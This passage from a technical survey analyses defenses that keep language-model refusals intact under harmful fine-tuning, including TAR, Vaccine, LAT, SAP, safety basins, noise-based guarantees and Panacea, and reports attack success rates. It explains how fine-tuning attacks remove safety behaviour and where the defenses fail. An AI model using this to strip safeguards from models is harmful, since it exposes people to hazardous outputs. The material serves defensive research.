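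where $L_{\text{TR}}$ measures how far the attack has succeeded and $L_{\text{retain}}$ preserves general ability. The procedure first applies an ordinary safeguard, such as an unlearning method. Then, for each update, it fine-tunes the model on harmful data for 64 steps, computes the gradient of $L_{\text{TR}}$ at several points along the way, and applies the accumulated gradient to the weights from before the attack. Differentiating through all 64 steps would be too expensive, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed displacement, much as SAM and Booster do with their single steps.

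For unlearning, Tamirisa and colleagues first considered maximizing the attacker's loss after the simulated attack. This training raised the loss sharply for the first few steps of an attack, but the loss was low again at later steps. Huang and colleagues tried a similar objective while developing Booster, and their model collapsed into repeating a single word.

TAR instead maximizes entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. If a model gives all 128,256 tokens in Llama-3's vocabulary the same probability, its loss is $\ln 128{,}256 \approx 11.8$ per token on any text. The researchers aim "to flatten the adversary's loss at a high value." Booster's penalty covers only how steeply the loss falls, while TAR's objective also determines how high it is.

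In one hazardous-biology attack on a model trained with TAR, the attacker's loss stayed above 7 for all 1,000 steps, more than 15 times the 64 steps simulated in training. Against LLMU, an ordinary unlearning method, the loss fell in under 20 steps to the level where hazardous knowledge returned. Increasing the number of simulated steps from 8 to 16, 32 and 64 kept the attacker's loss high for progressively longer. This training takes considerable compute, since 750 updates with 64 simulated steps each amount to 48,000 attack steps.

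The main tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and up to 26 attacks per subject, each 500 steps long. The table gives accuracy on WMDP, averaged over the attacks. General knowledge is accuracy on the other MMLU subjects before any attack. Guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | Undefended | RMU, before and after attack | TAR, before and after attack | General knowledge, undefended and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
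| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2%, 64.9% | 28.1%, 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5%, 46.0% | 28.4%, 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5%, 42.2% | 23.6%, 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

TAR held up far better than RMU on average, but it lowered general knowledge scores by 8 to 13 points. Reducing $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ from 4 to 1 recovered most of this loss in the biology model, raising its general score to 62.5%. However, its accuracy on the suppressed material after the attacks rose from 35.2% to 39.9%. The attacks also damaged the TAR models' general ability. This could deter attackers, but it could equally harm an ordinary customer whose data happened to include some of the suppressed material.

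An average over attacks can hide the ones that succeed, and a real attacker needs only one. TAR was less consistent against LoRA fine-tuning, which it had not simulated. Attacks that combined harmless and hazardous text restored biology accuracy to 58.7% in an earlier version trained without simulating them. Simulating 64-step versions of these attacks during training cut the restored accuracy to 29.7%, even when the attacks ran for 500 steps. TAR can therefore train a model to resist an attack its developers anticipated, but the protection does not reliably extend to other attacks. Rosati and colleagues quickly broke a TAR model at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, which the original biology tests did not include.

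Refusals were harder to protect. For these, TAR sets $L_{\text{TR}}$ to the DPO loss, with refusals as the preferred answers, computed after the simulated attack. This protects the safe behavior along the attacker's path, as Antibody's refusal term does for one step, but Tamirisa and colleagues note that it does not necessarily flatten the attacker's loss. They attacked the TAR model and the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ten passes over 541 harmful conversations, using five different training settings. Afterwards, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% on the original. Before the attack, they succeeded more often on the TAR model (31.4%) than on the original (14.7%), and TAR had lowered the model's score for conversational ability from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

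Qi and colleagues found that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the attacker's data. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the problem to a software fault that had reused training orders in their tests. Their corrected results, which the tables above use, were consistent for 500 steps but not for 1,000. Some comparisons also use a much weaker version of TAR. Hossain and colleagues point out that the TAR baseline in the T-Vaccine experiments simulated only one step of plain gradient descent, while the original simulated 64 steps with AdamW, a variant of Adam.

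## What robustness in one space implies in the other

Fine-tuning changes weights, so Vaccine and LAT can help against it only if training a model to tolerate hidden-state shifts also makes it tolerate weight changes. A short calculation shows how far it does for a single linear layer.

### From hidden states to weights

Vaccine's reasoning rests on the identity $(W + E)h = Wh + Eh$. If fine-tuning adds $E$ to a layer's weight matrix $W$, the output for a hidden state $h$ shifts by $Eh$. But $E$ cannot produce every pattern of shifts, because each token's shift depends on its hidden state and the same $E$ has to produce the shifts for every token of every prompt. Neither constraint applies to the adversaries in Vaccine and LAT.

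The operator norm $\|E\|$ is the largest factor by which $E$ can stretch a vector, so $\|Eh\| \le \|E\|\,\|h\|$. Suppose a model keeps refusing a set of prompts under every combination of output shifts in which no token's output moves by more than $r$. Let $M$ be the length of the longest hidden state that enters the layer on those prompts. Any weight change with

$$\|E\| \le \frac{r}{M}$$

then moves each output by at most $r$, so the model still refuses. For $r = 2$ and $M = 50$, the limit is 0.04.

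The model must tolerate simultaneous shifts at all tokens, because a weight change affects every token and attention can combine the effects. The limit also depends on how a defense measures $r$. If the cap applies to the combined length of the shifts over a whole prompt, $M$ must be the combined length of the hidden states. For 100 tokens with hidden states of length 50, $M$ is 500 and the limit falls to 0.004.

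Gradient descent makes full use of whatever norm it has. For one token, the gradient of a loss with respect to $W$ is $g h^{\top}$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. A plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ adds $E = -\eta\, g h^{\top}$, which shifts that token's output by

$$Eh = -\eta \|h\|^2 g$$

No other change with the same operator norm could shift it farther.

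A random weight change shifts a hidden state much less than a change of the same overall size that is aligned with that state. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, it shifts the state only about 1/64 as far. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that a random change of fixed overall size hurts a wide network less than a narrow one, and that the wide network's hidden states shift less. Testing a defended model with random weight noise would therefore understate what fine-tuning can do.

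### From weights back to hidden states

For a single hidden state $h$, a suitable weight change can reproduce any given output shift $d$. The smallest such change is $E = d h^{\top} / \|h\|^2$, with norm $\|d\| / \|h\|$. If a model processed only one hidden state, tolerating weight changes of norm up to $\rho$ would be the same as tolerating output shifts of norm up to $\rho\|h\|$. The two properties differ because many hidden states pass through the same weights.

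Let the columns of a matrix $H$ be several hidden states, and the columns of $D$ the shifts an adversary wants for them. If the hidden states are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others), the smallest weight change that produces all the shifts is

$$E = D (H^{\top} H)^{-1} H^{\top}, \qquad \|E\| \le \frac{\|D\|}{\sigma_{\min}(H)}$$

The smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}(H)$, is the length of the shortest combination of the hidden states with coefficients whose squares add up to one. When two hidden states nearly coincide, it is close to zero, and some choices of $D$ require a very large weight change.

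If two hidden states have length 50 and lie a distance of 1 apart, shifting both outputs by 2 in the same direction takes a weight change $E$ of norm about 0.04. Shifting them by 2 in opposite directions takes a norm 100 times as large, because $E$ must turn the difference between the states, which has length 1, into a vector of length 4. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2019) covers a similar case, in which moving two inputs in perpendicular directions requires a matrix of norm at least $\sqrt{2}/\epsilon$ when the inputs lie $\epsilon$ apart.

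A model could therefore tolerate every weight change up to norm 3.9 in this layer and still fail when the two outputs shift by 2 in opposite directions. Robustness to small weight changes does not protect against jailbreaks that cause such shifts by altering each prompt differently. Small weight changes cannot produce these shifts, so training against the shifts may reduce a model's ability somewhat without making it more durable.

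Sharing weights does little to constrain a harmful fine-tuning attack, though. An attacker who wants compliance on every request may need roughly the same shift on all of them, which is the easiest kind to produce with shared weights. Du and colleagues found that much of the damage from fine-tuning runs along a single refusal direction, which suggests that such a shift exists.

Sharing weights across tokens also has effects in ordinary training. In *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed that noise in the weights of earlier layers affects different tokens in correlated ways, because those layers apply the same weights to every token. They gave each token its own trainable bias vector to make the noise more varied.

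SAM shares its perturbation across examples as well as tokens. Write $L_i(E)$ for the loss on example $i$ after a weight change $E$ to the layer, and $\tilde{L}_i(\delta_i)$ for its loss when the layer's outputs shift by $\delta_i$, with no token moving by more than $\rho M$. Then

$$\max_{\|E\| \le \rho} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(E) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|E_i\| \le \rho} L_i(E_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta_i} \tilde{L}_i(\delta_i)$$

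SAM minimizes an estimate of the left-hand side, using one perturbation for the whole batch. Untargeted LAT minimizes something closer to the right-hand side. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* (2021) targets the middle term, where each example has its own worst weight change. Computing these changes separately would be slow, so the method counts some examples in the batch more heavily when it searches for the shared perturbation.

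### What an average can hide

Flat weights do imply some robustness to hidden-state shifts on average. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, start from the identity

$$W(h + Ah) = (W + WA)h$$

which turns a shift $Ah$ in the layer's input into a weight change $WA$. They consider a model at a local minimum of its average loss and shift each hidden state by a fraction $\delta$ of its length in a random direction. If the correct answers stay the same under these shifts, the average loss rises by at most about

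$$\frac{\delta^2}{2m}\,\kappa$$

where $m$ is the dimension of $h$ and $\kappa$ is a curvature measure scaled by the size of the weights. The result averages over both directions and examples, so a large rise on one example can disappear among small changes on the others.

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, describes an error in applying such a result to individual inputs. A method published earlier in 2026 used flatness to certify how far an input could move before its loss rose by a given amount. Its formula for individual examples wrongly omitted the gradient term, on the assumption that the gradient is zero at a minimum. At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of individual examples can all be nonzero and still cancel out.

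Opazo's counterexample has three training examples with the same input, two labeled 1 and one labeled 0. The best classifier gives label 1 a probability of two thirds. Moving the input by 1% raises the loss on a label-1 example by 0.00232, more than 210 times the formula's limit of 0.000011. Opazo also shifted the last hidden states of five CIFAR-10 image classifiers by 0.1% of their length, and the loss rose by more than the curvature term in all 10,240 combinations of model and image. The missing gradient term was typically about 10 times as large as the curvature term.

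A valid bound has to keep the gradient. For a shift $d$ in the last hidden state, Opazo proves that the loss rises by at most

$$\|d\|\,\|g_h\| + \tfrac{1}{8} D_W^2 \|d\|^2$$

where $g_h$ is that example's own gradient with respect to the hidden state and $D_W$ is the largest distance between two rows of the final weight matrix. In safety training, cancellation matters less for the training prompts themselves once the average safety loss is close to zero, because then no single prompt can have a large loss. It could still matter for harmful requests outside the training data.

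### Where the guarantee breaks down

The limit $r/M$ holds exactly for one layer, but fine-tuning usually changes many. An edit to an early layer alters the hidden states that enter every later layer, so the shift at layer $l$ becomes $E_l \tilde{h}_l$, where $\tilde{h}_l$ is the hidden state in the altered model. A model that tolerates shifts at all layers together is still safe if their combined size stays within its cap. Because the layers share this cap, spreading a cap of 2 evenly over 32 layers leaves $2/\sqrt{32} \approx 0.35$ for each, which lowers the weight limit in the example from 0.04 to 0.007. If training perturbs only some layers, the guarantee does not cover edits to layers after the last perturbed one.

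The guarantee is also limited to the prompts on which the model tolerates the shifts. On a new request, the hidden states might have larger norms, or the model might start out closer to complying. In the original Vaccine experiments, a larger radius flattened the safety loss on the training data but did not change the harmful score on new requests.

Vaccine takes one gradient step to look for the worst shift within $r$, and LAT takes several, but either search can miss it. So even on the training prompts, low loss under the shifts they find is evidence of robustness but does not prove that the model tolerates every shift within $r$.

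Finally, the weight change may be too large. Adam's first step moves each weight by about the learning rate. At a rate of $10^{-5}$, the update to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has an operator norm of about 0.001 if the signs of its entries are random, and about 0.04 if they line up perfectly, as they do when the gradient comes from a single token. Real updates should usually fall in between. If successive steps point in the same direction, full fine-tuning could therefore reach the limit of 0.04 in one to a few dozen steps.

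Because of these gaps, the algebra cannot certify any of the defenses in practice. It does explain why hidden-state training could help against small weight changes, and it shows that the quantities to measure are the lengths of the hidden states and the operator norms of the updates.

### The duality between SAM and adversarial training

Researchers have looked for the same connection in image classifiers, where adversarial training perturbs the input image. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, compare two ways to disturb a linear layer with input $x$:

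$$W(x + \delta) = Wx + W\delta, \qquad (W + E)x = Wx + Ex$$

Perturbing a layer's weights and perturbing its input both give the later layers a shifted version of $Wx$. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect a model that tolerates weight perturbations to tolerate input perturbations too. This is only an intuition, since the two kinds of shift need not overlap much. Their formula for SAM also gives each example its own worst weight change, which makes SAM look closer to adversarial training than it is in practice.

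They support the intuition with a simple linear classifier. One feature of the input is reliable: it matches the label with probability $p$, and small perturbations cannot change its sign. The other features are weak. Each has an average value of only $\eta$ in the direction of the label, so a small perturbation can push it the wrong way. Adversarial training with perturbations up to $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is less than $\eta$, multiplies the relative weight on the reliable feature by

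$$\frac{\eta}{\eta - \epsilon}$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the classifier relies on that feature twice as much. SAM also increases this reliance, but for small perturbations the increase grows only with the square of their size, so SAM needs a much larger perturbation to have the same effect.

The table shows how a small residual network performed on CIFAR-100 when Zhang and colleagues attacked it with image perturbations of length up to 32/255, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. SGD is plain stochastic gradient descent.

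| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SGD | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.4$ | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.5$ | 77.8% | 30.1% |
| Adversarial training, radius 16/255 | 74.3% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial training, radius 128/255 | 64.2% | 57.5% |

SAM improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack over SGD. Zhang and colleagues recommend it as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy matters more. But adversarial training at the smaller radius had clean accuracy only 4.4 points lower than SAM at $\rho = 0.4$, and more than double the accuracy under attack. Adversarial training is therefore still the better choice when the main concern is perturbed inputs.

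SAM's benefit also varied with the architecture. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under attack from 31.7% to 43.6% for the small residual network, but only from 39.6% to 42.0% for a wider one and from 21.3% to 24.2% for a vision transformer. In a film review classifier, it lowered the success rate of one word-replacement attack from 22.7% to 17.1%.

Flatness itself probably does not account for these gains. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) says that flatness of the ordinary loss "cannot be expected to correlate with robustness" and instead measures flatness of the loss on adversarially perturbed inputs. The two results are compatible if SAM helps by changing which features a model learns, as the simple classifier suggests, and not just by flattening the loss.

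For fine-tuning, the larger limitation is that all these experiments train with weight perturbations and test with input perturbations. Fan and colleagues did the same when they found that SAM protected unlearned models against adversarial prompts. Vaccine and LAT depend on the reverse, that robustness to perturbed hidden states carries over to changes in the weights. LAT's relearning tests come closer to testing this, but they did not show that LAT clearly slowed relearning.

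### Safety-aware probing

Safety-aware probing (SAP) also uses this connection, by perturbing hidden states during the customer's fine-tuning to change the direction of the weight updates. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), two of whom also co-wrote the SAM study, developed it in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* to explain and prevent the damage that harmless data can do to safety. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and compared the direction that improved the task with the direction that made the model less safe. In many layers, the cosine similarity between the two was above 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), so learning the task also pushed the model toward harmful answers.

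SAP measures safety with the difference between the two losses:

$$L_{\text{con}}(W) = L_{\text{safe}}(W) - L_{\text{harm}}(W)$$

Here $W$ stands for all the model's weights, and a lower value means a safer model. At each training step, SAP computes a small harmful weight change, $\Delta W = \epsilon \nabla L_{\text{con}}(W)$. It then asks how much this change would raise the loss on the customer's task when a perturbation $V$, the probe, shifts the hidden states:

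$$S(W, V) = L_{\text{task}}(W + \Delta W, V) - L_{\text{task}}(W, V)$$

SAP starts from $V = 0$ and takes one gradient step on $V$ to increase $S$. It then computes the gradient of the task loss with the probe in place, updates the weights with that gradient, and discards the probe. The experiments perturbed layers 11 to 20 and used 50 harmful requests, each with a safe and a harmful answer.

A first-order expansion shows why a larger $S$ should make the update safer. For small $\epsilon$,

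$$S(W, V) \approx \epsilon \, \nabla_W L_{\text{task}}(W, V)^{\top} \nabla L_{\text{con}}(W)$$

A plain gradient step on the task with learning rate $\alpha$ therefore changes $L_{\text{con}}$ by about $-(\alpha/\epsilon)\,S$. The larger $S$ is, the more safety improves, or the less it deteriorates, as the model learns the task. The experiments used AdamW, which rescales the gradient, so this relation holds only loosely for them.

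Vaccine trains the model to withstand a shift chosen to make refusals fail, whereas SAP's probe is a shift chosen so that learning the task under it does less harm. SAP's objective does not require the finished model to tolerate any particular shift.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 Alpaca examples and averaged the models' harmful scores. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score from 32.5 to 37.4, while SAP lowered it to 23.1 with no loss of task performance. Lisa, which alternates between safety examples and the customer's data, was second best at 25.9. Booster and Vaccine, which were designed for safety training before release, scored 27.6 and 29.2. SAP's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was larger on poisoned data. When a quarter of Llama2-7B's data was harmful, its score was 29.1 with SAP and 47.4 without it. SAP took about 2.5 times as long per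 step but used almost no extra memory.

Like Antibody's down-weighting, SAP works only where a company hosts the fine-tuning. To test whether training with SAP made models harder to attack afterwards, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the trained models on harmful requests without SAP. The earlier training kept the harmful score lower during the first eight steps, but by 100 steps the reduction was only 5%.

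They also tried an attack that reversed the sign of the probe to steer the weights toward harmful behavior. After 10 epochs (passes over the data), the SAP model's harmful score had risen only from below 24 to 27.6, while an ordinarily fine-tuned model reached about 60 by epoch 5. This is weak evidence of how well SAP would protect an open-weight model, because an attacker can train directly on harmful answers without using the probe.

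## What a flat region around the weights guarantees

SAM and random smoothing aim to leave a model's weights in a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the safety loss. How far fine-tuning can move the weights before refusals fail depends on the curvature of the loss and the direction of the movement.

### Damage and distance

Let $\Delta$ be the total change that fine-tuning makes to the weights $w$. To second order, the safety loss afterwards is

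$$L(w + \Delta) \approx L(w) + \nabla L(w)^{\top}\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top} H \Delta$$

Safety training usually ends near a minimum, where the gradient is close to zero. The damage is then approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top} H \Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\Delta\|^2 \kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\Delta^{\top} H \Delta}{\|\Delta\|^2}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the curvature along the direction of the update. It cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which therefore gives a worst case as long as the approximation holds.

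The distance the weights can move before the loss rises by a given amount is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the curvature. Cutting the curvature fivefold therefore lets them move $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, times as far. For example, the loss rises by 0.5 at a distance of 0.1 when the curvature is 100, and at a distance of about 0.22 when the curvature is 20.

The number of extra training steps this requires depends on the path the weights take. If every step points the same way, distance grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the attacker needs 2.2 times as many steps or a learning rate 2.2 times as high. If the steps point in unrelated directions, distance grows with the square root of their number, so the attacker needs about five times as many. A harmful fine-tuning attack keeps pushing toward compliance, so it is probably closer to the first case.

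The estimate applies to the safety loss only, because a released model is not near a minimum of the harmful loss.

In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) applied the estimate to a kind of safety training. They trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on one task and then on another. Three of the tasks were about safety: recognizing toxic statements, answering questions without relying on stereotypes, and responding well to criticism of an offensive remark. The other three were sets of science and common-sense questions. Training on science questions after the stereotype questions lowered accuracy on the stereotype questions by 43 points. In the reverse order, accuracy on the science questions fell by only 1 point.

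Two of the three safety tasks ended in markedly sharper minima than the other tasks, measured by the largest eigenvalue. Across tasks, sharpness accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting. This correlation is strong, but the tasks also differed in format and difficulty, and none tested whether a model refuses harmful requests after an attack.

### Sharpness-aware pretraining

*Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning* (Li and Fang, 2024) also linked flatness to forgetting in language models and used SAM to reduce it. The strongest evidence so far comes from *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used SAM in pretraining.

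They pretrained models of 20 to 150 million parameters with either SAM or the standard optimizer AdamW, then fine-tuned each at many learning rates. They compared runs that had learned the new task equally well and measured how much the loss on general pretraining text had risen. For a 60-million-parameter model fine-tuned on StarCoder, a collection of computer code, the loss rose by 0.1 after SAM and by 0.5 after AdamW. That is 80% less forgetting, the same reduction that a fivefold cut in curvature would give if fine-tuning moved the weights equally far.

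Watts and colleagues also tested whether curvature explains the result. They computed $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top} H \Delta$ for the actual fine-tuning updates and compared it with the observed rise in loss. The estimate was close at low fine-tuning learning rates, but it was usually too high, and the overestimate grew with the learning rate. SAM had lowered the curvature along the direction of fine-tuning, which supports the explanation. But curvature may not be the whole cause, because each model also took its own path during fine-tuning.

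Pretraining entirely with SAM roughly doubles the computation, so for a larger test the researchers used it only at the end. They took OLMo-2-1B, an open model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion with either SAM or the standard method. After fine-tuning on the mathematics dataset MetaMath, the SAM model's average benchmark score dropped 31% less than the standard model's. The drop was 22% smaller on a second mathematics dataset and 35% smaller on a set of general instructions, but SAM did not help when the fine-tuning data was about music. SAM also reduced the loss from 4-bit quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory, by 40%. Before fine-tuning or quantization, the two models scored almost the same, 42.9 with SAM and 43.2 without.

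These experiments measure how much general ability a model retains after ordinary fine-tuning, not whether its refusals survive an attack. Forgetting is an unwanted side effect when someone trains a model on code, but an attacker chooses data that removes refusals and can keep training until they are gone. SAM also flattened the pretraining loss in these experiments, which does not guarantee that the safety loss will be flat once a developer adds refusal training.

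### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured refusals directly, but under random weight changes. They drew a random direction and scaled the part for each layer to the length of that layer's weights, giving a direction $\hat{d}$. They then evaluated

$$S(w + \alpha \hat{d})$$

at 20 values of $\alpha$. With this scaling, $\alpha = 0.1$ changes each layer by 10% of its length. $S$ is the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that the model does not refuse. They used 80 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, and searched the answers for typical refusal phrases.

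Peng and colleagues tested four models, including Llama2-7B-chat and Llama3-8B-instruct. In all four, the success rate stayed near its original level throughout a region around the weights, which they call the safety basin, and jumped almost like a step beyond it. They found the same shape when a separate safety model judged the answers, and the basin was wider in Llama2-13B than in the 7B version.

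They summarize the basin in a score called VISAGE:

$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim U(-0.5,\, 0.5)}\bigl[100 - S(\alpha)\bigr] \quad \text{over points with } S(\alpha) < 100$$

The score is an average over three random directions, and a higher score means a safer neighborhood. The definition leaves out points where every request succeeds, so the score measures the average depth of the basin more than its width, and a narrow basin can still score well.

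Peng and colleagues propose VISAGE as a way to predict how well a model will withstand fine-tuning. Llama2-7B-chat scored 85.3 and Vicuna-7B scored 73.3, and after fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples, Llama2 was the safer of the two, as predicted. But attacks succeeded on 90% of the requests for Llama2 and 95% for Vicuna, so both models had lost nearly all their refusals. Two models are also too few to validate a predictor. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) still uses the score, computing it from 100 random directions.

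The basin's edge looks sudden partly because Peng and colleagues had the model choose its most likely next token every time. A refusal could therefore become much less probable without changing the output. In the two-answer model used earlier to compare SAM with Booster, the log-odds of refusing could fall steadily from 5 to just above zero while the model still refused every time. The refusal rate can thus stay flat while the safety loss steadily rises.

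Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found this difference between measures in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They found basins for safety, mathematics and coding when they scored finished answers as right or wrong, but a smooth landscape when they scored likelihoods. They argue that the plateau is more than a threshold effect, because random noise changed the wording of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals without turning them into compliance. This shows that refusing does not depend on one fixed string of tokens, but there could still be a threshold between refusing and complying.

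Counting every response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack also counts gibberish. At $\alpha = -0.25$, Llama2-7B-chat fluently answered a request for a tutorial on computer viruses, but at $\alpha = \pm 0.5$ its output was nonsense. The outer part of the landscape therefore includes both unsafe models and broken ones.

A basin measured this way covers only random changes to the weights. The formal definition in *AsFT* (2025) requires safety along randomly drawn directions. Fine-tuning does not move the weights in a random direction, so it can take them out of the basin along narrow directions that a random search would almost never find.

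### A guarantee from Gaussian noise

Chen and colleagues derived a bound that covers every direction, including the worst one. Let $S(w)$ now be the share of harmful requests that a model handles safely, from 0 to 1, and let $p(w)$ be its average after adding Gaussian noise to every weight:

$$p(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\bigl[S(w + \epsilon)\bigr]$$

For any fine-tuning update $\Delta$,

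$$p(w + \Delta) \ge \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}\bigl(p(w)\bigr) - \frac{\|\Delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The result comes from randomized smoothing, a method for certifying that small changes to an input will not alter a classifier's answer. Chen and colleagues apply it to weights instead of inputs.

The formula's worst case is a model that is safe only while its weights stay on one side of a flat boundary. If noise of size $\sigma$ leaves the model safe 90% of the time, the boundary is $1.28\sigma$ away. Moving the weights that distance straight toward the boundary puts them on the boundary, where noise makes the model unsafe half the time. No other arrangement of safe and unsafe weights allows safety to fall faster, so the bound holds in general.

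For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues found that average safety on AdvBench was at least 0.9 with $\sigma = 0.003$. They also measured how far several kinds of fine-tuning moved the model. The last column below shows the result of their formula for each distance, with $p(w) = 0.9$.

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance moved | Guaranteed average safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90% |
| Hypothetical small update | 0.001 | 83% |
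| Hypothetical update of length $\sigma$ | 0.003 | 61% |
| Edge of the "guaranteed region" | 0.01 | 2% |
| Harmful fine-tuning, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | 0.071 | 0% |
| Alpaca instructions, learning rate $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.25 | 0% |
| Alpaca instructions, learning rate $10^{-5}$ | 3.14 | 0% |

The bound is valid but gives no useful guarantee at realistic distances. Even the gentlest attack in the table, which Chen and colleagues describe as only 10 training steps, moves the weights about seven times the distance to the edge of what they call the guaranteed region. To guarantee 50% safety after that attack, the model would have to stay 90% safe under noise about 18 times as large. An appendix to the paper gives $\sigma$ as 0.03 instead of 0.003, but that value would guarantee only 14% safety.

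Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning goes beyond the guaranteed region. They point out that it stays well inside the basin, whose radius they put at about 251. That figure is the typical length of the noise:

$$0.003 \times \sqrt{7 \times 10^9} \approx 251$$

Noise of this length spreads over 7 billion dimensions, so it moves the weights by only about 0.003 along any one direction chosen in advance, but an update can put its whole length into a single direction. The basin's radius is therefore about 25,000 times the guaranteed distance, and only the guaranteed distance applies to an attacker who can choose the direction.

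The guarantee also applies only to the fine-tuned model with noise added, not to the fine-tuned model itself. A company hosting the model could add noise before each use, but someone with the weights would have no reason to.

### Enlarging the basin

A larger $\sigma$ would strengthen the bound, so Chen and colleagues tried to widen the basin during pretraining. At each step, their method adds Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ to the weights, computes the gradient at the perturbed weights and applies it to the unperturbed weights. Fan and colleagues' random smoothing for unlearning uses the same idea.

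They tested it on a GPT-2 model with 127 million parameters. The table shows the loss on the original pretraining text after random noise is added to the weights and after fine-tuning on C4, a collection of web pages. The distances are divided by the square root of the number of weights, so they show the typical change per weight.

| Pretraining method | Unchanged | Random noise, 0.035 per weight | Fine-tuning, 0.00035 per weight |
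|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 7.41 | 8.53 |
| SAM, $\rho = 1$ | 3.08 | 5.01 | 8.26 |
| Gaussian noise | 3.11 | 3.52 | 6.69 |

Noise training made the model far more tolerant of noise and somewhat more tolerant of fine-tuning. SAM did slightly better than noise training when fine-tuning moved the weights by up to 0.0002 per weight, but worse from 0.00025 onward. At 0.0002, the loss was 4.47 with SAM and 4.55 with noise training. The model trained with noise learned a new instruction dataset about as fast as the AdamW model, so the wider basin had not made it harder to train.

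In the same experiment, fine-tuning raised the loss more than random noise did in every row, although it moved the weights only a hundredth as far. This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' argument that ordinary fine-tuning should do no more damage than random noise because it is meant to improve the model. Resistance to noise may still help rank pretraining methods, but fine-tuning can't safely move the weights nearly as far as noise can. The experiment did not test refusals, and its 127-million-parameter model is tiny by current standards.

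### Adding noise after the attack

Adding noise to the weights after an attack can also test the region that the attack reached. In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama2-7B on school mathematics problems with 10% harmful examples mixed in, then added Gaussian noise to the fine-tuned weights. The model's loss on harmful examples rose, and it gave fewer harmful answers. More noise reduced harmful answers further but also made the model worse at mathematics, with accuracy falling to 0.7% at the highest noise level.

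The quadratic estimate explains why noise would raise the harmful loss. After an attack, the weights are near a minimum of the attacker's loss, and noise raises that loss in proportion to the loss's average curvature, as in random smoothing. The attack had therefore not reached a region so flat that noise had no effect on compliance. This does not show that the harmful region is narrower than the original safety basin, because Wang and colleagues did not test the same noise on the model before the attack.

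It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the model refusing again. The harmful score counts gibberish as safe, whereas Peng and colleagues' measure counts it as unsafe, so a badly damaged model could seem to recover on the first measure and fail on the second. The loss of mathematical ability suggests that at least the strongest noise did general damage.

The full Panacea method gives better evidence because it largely preserves task performance. It replaces random noise with a step of length $\rho$ along $u$, the direction in which the harmful loss rises fastest. During the customer's fine-tuning, Panacea minimizes

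$$L_{\text{task}}(w) - \lambda \bigl[ L_{\text{harm}}(w + \rho u) - L_{\text{harm}}(w) \bigr]$$

and afterwards it adds the last $\rho u$ to the weights permanently. Here $L_{\text{task}}$ covers all the customer's data, including any harmful examples. Booster penalizes the slope of the harmful loss so that an attacker's step achieves less, whereas Panacea rewards a steep slope so that the company's corrective step achieves more.

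Wang and colleagues compared the models just before and just after the final step, using the mathematics task with 10% harmful data.

| Model | Harmful score, before step | Harmful score, after step | Task accuracy, before step | Task accuracy, after step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 44.3 | 20.1 | 16.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemma2-9B | 39.6 | 10.7 | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 14.1 | 5.2 | 65.7% | 65.4% |

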